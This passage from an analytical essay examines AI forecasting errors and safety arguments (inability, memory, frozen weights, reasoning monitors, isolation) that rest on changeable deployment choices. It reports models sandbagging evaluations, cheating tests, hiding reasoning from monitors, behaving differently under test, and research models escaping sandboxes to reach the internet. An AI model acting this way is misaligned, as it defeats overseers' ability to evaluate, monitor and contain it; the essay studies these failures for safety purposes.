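Another forecast shows how ordinary these errors can be. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a prediction from early 2026 that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. The prediction extended the trend from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after its predecessor, and the forecaster concluded that the guess had been too low. November's figure of 27 hours is well within the range, though METR had changed its tasks by then. Both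 the prediction and the reassessment were based on how fast the horizon was growing.

Mathematics is a partial exception. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027, partly because Todd suspected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas. That was a belief about a limit, but Todd held it tentatively and gave a probability. The researchers whose median forecast was 2054 may have believed something similar, but the survey median doesn't show their reasons.

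The clearest recent case is the November 2025 essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence". It puts the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000. Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of play to master the video game StarCraft II. The essay generously assumes that a professional needs 23 years of practice, and calculates that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. It adds that top players could study AlphaStar and learn to beat it, while AlphaStar stayed the same.

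AlphaStar's slow training and its fixed skills are separate limits. The learning method made training slow, while the skills were fixed because DeepMind chose to stop training. The essay addresses this objection, arguing that AlphaStar would have learned too slowly to keep up even if training had continued. But it treats weak generalisation as a fundamental feature of deep learning as we know it. It asks why language models had never produced one correct new idea in any academic field, and doubts that a million times more data and computing power would change that. Within a year, OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem, found by its AI. By Todd's account, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics.

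The essay's forecast for 2032 isn't due yet, and some of its arguments, such as the one about the electricity that further training would need, have nothing to do with frozen skills. Its claim about new ideas failed because it treated the track record of the models then available as a limit on the whole approach, much as readers of *Perceptrons* had done. But there is no sign that similar reasoning led to the low forecasts for benchmarks and revenue that make up most of Todd's comparison.

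## How have they distorted safety arguments?

Developers often argue that a model is safe because it can't do serious harm. Some set this out in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If that limit comes from a deployment choice, a product team can reverse the choice in an afternoon without updating the safety case.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several ways to argue that a robber won't steal a diamond. An inability argument is that the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, so the diamond is safe anywhere. A control argument is that the robber is in jail, which assumes that the walls, locks and guards stay the same, as well as the robber. Several reassuring arguments about language models are control arguments that depend on how the model is deployed, although people state them as inability arguments.

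### What does an inability argument hold fixed?

An inability argument assumes as little as possible about how the system is deployed or modified. Clymer and colleagues require the system to be too weak to cause a catastrophe even if the developer published its weights and removed every restriction. The claim therefore has to hold for any prompt, with any harness and after some further training.

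Developers can't safely ask a model to build a bioweapon, so they use proxy tasks, such as answering questions about bioweapon development. The argument then needs roughly these premises:

1. A model that fails the proxy tasks couldn't carry out the dangerous strategies.
2. The model fails them even after fine-tuning meant to make it pass.
3. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability if the model has it.
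4. The model will keep failing while it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
5. The testers are about as good at thinking of dangerous strategies as the users and the model.

Evaluators fine-tune the model because it can fail a test of something it is able to do, and an advanced model might even fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The evaluators do the proxy tasks themselves and train the model on recordings of how they did them. If the model still fails, Clymer and colleagues consider that better evidence of inability than failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards success but doesn't directly encourage intelligent exploration. Fine-tuning can also miss an ability, for instance if there are too few recordings or the model would do the task by a different method. Clymer and colleagues admit that nobody understands well when this kind of fine-tuning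 works.

The testers also won't find the best possible harness, so they need a margin of safety:

difficulty of the dangerous task − difficulty of the hardest version the model can do > improvement anyone could add before the next test

The margin has to be large, given the gains that Davidson's team found from better prompts, tools and software. The developer can also keep testing after release, but this helps only if the weights are still secret, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

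In late 2024, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* described developers as relying mainly on inability arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) used one in its sketch of a safety case for a system of that time. Clymer and colleagues expected such arguments to stop working before AI could automate half of all cognitive work, because a model that useful would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

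In cybersecurity, developers can no longer argue that their strongest models are safe because they lack dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company decided in August 2026 that its Astra models might have what it classes as critical cyber capabilities. The developer of such a model has to argue that it is safe because it behaves well or because of the restrictions on it. Safety now depends on deployment choices much more than it did two years ago, so mistaking a deployment choice for a permanent limit matters more.

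### Does a model without memory have no long-term aims?

One reassuring argument starts from forgetting:

1. A harmful plan that takes weeks requires an aim that lasts for weeks.
2. A model keeps nothing from one session to the next.
3. So a model can't pursue such a plan.

People seldom write out the full argument, but some rely on part of it. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* warns that updates to long-term memory could turn a model that occasionally schemes (secretly works against the people in charge) into one that does so consistently. This implies that forgetting offers some protection.

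The claim that a model keeps nothing depends on deployment, since it is true of a bare call but false of ChatGPT or Claude with memory switched on. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that memory can change what a model does with the values it already has. A note about where to file reports only makes an agent more useful, but a note concluding that AI agents are a kind of person could change whom the agent tries to help and protect, even with the same weights and the same trained concern for people. Herd compares this to a child who learns where meat comes from and becomes a vegetarian.

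When Herd wrote this in April 2025, developers closely directed what their agents remembered, because the agents weren't competent enough to choose for themselves. Claude Code and ChatGPT now save notes on their own. Herd doubts that developers can neatly separate the lessons that shift an agent's values from those that make it useful.

There is little evidence that memory changes values in practice. Herd mentions reports of chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, claiming to be self-aware and to want to survive, possibly because of saved notes, but hadn't examined the reports closely. Herd also mentions long conversations between models that ended in radical statements, which would mean that a full context window is enough to change a model's values. A proper test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give an agent a simple memory, run it in a simulated text world and record what it comes to believe.

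The argument has a gap even if the model has no memory. If training has put an aim into the weights, every session starts with that aim, so the model doesn't have to remember it. The model would lack a record of its progress, but it could often reconstruct one by reading the code it had changed or the emails it had sent.

### Is the tested model the one people use?

Government institutes that test AI rely on a different argument, which Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes:

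1. Evaluators test a model and report on its risks.
2. The developer freezes the weights, so people use the same model that the evaluators tested.
3. So the report describes the model people use.

Amodei made a similar point in a February 2026 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat. He said that millions of agents with one fixed set of weights are like the same person in many situations, so "the alignment is a constant thing", and that this had made the problem easier.

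Freezing the weights is a deployment choice. The Oxford initiative imagines CodeBot, a coding assistant that updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. CodeBot passes its safety tests before release. It then gets better at exploiting software flaws because security researchers discuss them with it. It also learns to give in when users push back against a refusal, because they often have a legitimate reason. It may even learn to recognise formal tests by their style and behave more cautiously during them. After six months, the evaluators' report no longer describes the model in use. Constant testing might not solve this, because CodeBot would learn from the tests too.

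CodeBot is hypothetical, and the initiative offers no measurements. But with Cursor's five-hour cycle, a three-week outside evaluation would be about 100 versions out of date when it finished. Cursor does run its own tests on each version.

The initiative treats an evaluation of a frozen model as valid until the next update. But freezing the weights only keeps the network the same, and the result holds only if the harness also matches the one used in testing. GPT-5.6 Sol's jump on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles came from its harness, so anyone who had tested it for dangerous abilities in the old harness might have badly underestimated it.

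Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, argue that the main burden of updating a released model is "loss of certification", not computing time. Benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact file. An ordinary update produces a different file, so the owner has to obtain them all again. Liu and colleagues don't measure this burden, but they propose a way to reduce it.

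Companies often shrink a model by rounding each weight to one of 16 values. If two neighbouring values are 0.1 and 0.2, and the next is 0.3, everything between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2. A weight can therefore move within that interval without changing the rounded file. Liu and colleagues train the weights in a form that can't leave their intervals:

w_i = ŵ_i + M_i tanh(z_i)

ŵ_i is the rounded value, training adjusts z_i, and M_i is no more than the distance to the nearer edge of the interval. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no amount of training can push a weight over the edge. Tested on several open models, the method stored 83% to 99% of a set of real facts. Rounding the weights again gave back the released file, and the owner could remove the update by subtracting it.

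The updated model still behaves differently, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that the old approval applies to it. In one run, the first of six updates lowered the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, by 8.2 points, even though every weight they had constrained still rounded to its released value. In another run, they forced a failed update back inside the intervals, but the model remained useless at predicting text.

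These results are a problem for one of the Oxford initiative's proposals, which is to let a model learn only while it stays within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. Small changes in weights can produce large changes in behaviour, so limiting how far the weights move wouldn't be enough. The initiative also suggests detailed logs of what a model has learned, automatic re-evaluation when it drifts too far, and checks on whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals still work. It acknowledges that none of these is ready. Nobody knows how to reliably remove one lesson from the weights, though it is easy to delete a harmful note from a memory file.

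### Can people check a model's intentions by reading its reasoning?

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, made the best-known case for watching what models write as they think. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Put more boldly than they put it, the argument runs:

1. The most serious harms require long planning.
2. A transformer has to write out long planning, because it can't do it all in a forward pass.
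3. It writes in language that people can understand.
4. A monitor reads what it writes, and somebody acts on the warning.
5. So the monitor catches plans to do serious harm.

Monitoring has caught models cheating in tests, where they wrote things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. But Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the worst harms need much reasoning, and they warn that a model could write the harmless part of a plan and keep the rest in its internal computation. The experiments with hints showed that written reasoning often omits influences that a model doesn't need to write down. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn against a false sense of safety.

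Whether a monitor reads a model's reasoning is a deployment choice, and it probably mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents took part in a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts open models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said its monitoring system would probably have caught the agents, but the system wasn't running on them. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest.

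The need to write comes from the transformer's architecture, so this argument is stronger than the one about memory. But the developer can choose a different architecture for the next model. A design that repeats its layers can reason for longer without writing, and Korbak and colleagues named such designs as a threat.

They also described three ways that training could make reasoning unreadable. Rewarding only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning in clear English. Rewarding reasoning that looks good can teach a model to hide what it is doing. Even training only the final answer can affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

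Just over a year later, some of this had happened. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning, and said the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible, and Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

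Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, covered reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", running the same layers repeatedly. OpenAI hasn't clearly confirmed this. Its chief scientist told Kahn's magazine, Fortune, that the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that the chief scientist had also co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report this sort of change. OpenAI reported the change, then released the model anyway.

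Davies and Bearman break the argument into five conditions: the model has to need written reasoning, the reasoning has to be readable, it has to match the real computation, the monitor has to catch harmful behaviour, and reading the reasoning has to add something to watching the model's actions. They measure the last of these as

uplift = share of harmful behaviour caught using reasoning and actions − share caught using actions alone

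If a monitor catches 85% of cases with the reasoning and 80% without it, the reasoning adds only 5 points, however readable it is. Davies and Bearman compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish against five indicators. At least one company had reported each indicator, but none had reported all five.

### Is a model harmless if it has no access?

The simplest safety argument is that a model can act only through the channels its harness provides, so a model with no dangerous channel can do no harm. Clymer and colleagues call this an isolation argument and count it as a kind of control. It depends on the harness being configured correctly, and people make mistakes when they configure it.

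On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitors detected a research model exploiting one of these mistakes to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. A month earlier, OpenAI had described new network controls designed so that breaking into one system wouldn't be enough to reach the internet. EconoTimes also reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the state says OpenAI's agents escaped testing environments.

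The argument also stops applying as a model moves towards release. OpenAI trains a model without live internet access, but its employees can later use the same model with access to the internet and the company's systems. An assurance about the research stage doesn't cover this later use, even though the weights may be identical.

A chatbot with no tools isn't fully isolated either, because the people who read its answers can act on them using access the model lacks. For example, Clymer and colleagues list the danger of a terrorist asking a chatbot for instructions.

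### What did older arguments get wrong?

Some arguments for worrying about AI made the opposite mistake. Long before ChatGPT, writers such as Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky considered systems that could improve their own programs. Such a system would have a reason to make itself more capable, and each improvement could help it make the next. It would also have a reason to protect its goals from change. Herd traces the idea of reflective stability to this work. A system is reflectively stable when its values have settled into a form it no longer wants to alter.

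These writers were describing possible future machines, and they didn't claim that every AI program would work this way. Applying their argument to a deployed chatbot as if it were already rewriting itself repeats the mirror-image error of assuming that this system can do something because some possible AI system can.

Because its weights are frozen, a deployed model can't gradually change itself by editing them during a conversation. Developers change the weights in separate steps, and can test, delay or cancel each version. If a model's values are bad, they at least stay the same long enough for people to study them.

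That protection is narrower than it may seem. Agents with editable notes may still change their beliefs, and Herd thinks reflection could make an agent's values more coherent, for better or worse. Fan and colleagues found that some models can also edit their own weights if they have access to them. AI systems also do a growing share of the research that produces their successors, so a cycle of improvement can run through a company's training process even if no model changes while in use. People can still interrupt that cycle between versions if they are willing to.

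### When is a chosen limit a real safeguard?

The strongest reply is that a limit can make people safer without being permanent, as long as somebody maintains it. A jail is also a limit that people choose to impose. Jails mostly work, and people rely on them even though the guards could open the doors.

OpenAI's ban on live internet access during training is a good example. Campbell (2026) reported it in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, and OpenAI gave a fuller account in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes, teams of the company's own models keep trying to escape or to reach the internet. If a research model succeeds, a system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. Another system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If that system fails, the most capable research models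 stop too. OpenAI doesn't claim that its barriers are impossible to breach.

The automatic pause is a large improvement. Under the general monitoring rules OpenAI published in August, the company aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. A model that writes 100 tokens a second could write 360,000 tokens in that hour, compared with 3,500 in 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or program orders the pause, so the figure doesn't account for harm that the monitors miss.

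A safeguard like this needs an owner with the authority to stop work, a test that tries to break it, and a way to warn everyone who relies on it when it changes. The other limits can be compared on the same terms:

| Limit | Owner | Test | Notice of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory between sessions | The product's makers, often the user | Look for traces of one session in the next | A changed setting or product announcement |
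| Frozen weights | The developer | Compare the running weights with the file that evaluators tested | A new version number |
| Readable reasoning | The developer's researchers | Measure what a monitor catches with and without it | The developer's safety report |
| No internet access in training | OpenAI's safety, security and research teams | Have models try to escape | An internal alert, and sometimes public disclosure |

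In every row, the owner could benefit from loosening the limit. Memory makes products more useful, and reasoning without text may be faster. Outside testing would help, but Davies and Bearman note that most published results on readable reasoning come from the companies' private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

Notice is often voluntary as well. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes one exception, under European rules. OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating, and to revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations raise the risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. However, the release of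 GPT-6 Astra showed that notice alone doesn't preserve a limit.

Amodei has suggested a much broader chosen limit. He told Douthat that he doubted continual learning was necessary, and that people might make AI safe partly by not allowing it. He was sceptical about an international agreement to take one path and not another, but didn't think it was hopeless. Not allowing continual learning would preserve the fixed model that evaluators depend on, and would be a smaller sacrifice than giving up AI altogether.

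A ban on changing weights would be hard to maintain. No single organisation controls every developer, and anyone with a downloaded model can keep training it, as the CLaaS researchers did with two chips. The ban also wouldn't cover saved notes, so it wouldn't prevent the changes in belief that worry Herd. In the same month that Amodei raised the idea with Douthat, he told Patel that Anthropic was working on continual learning.
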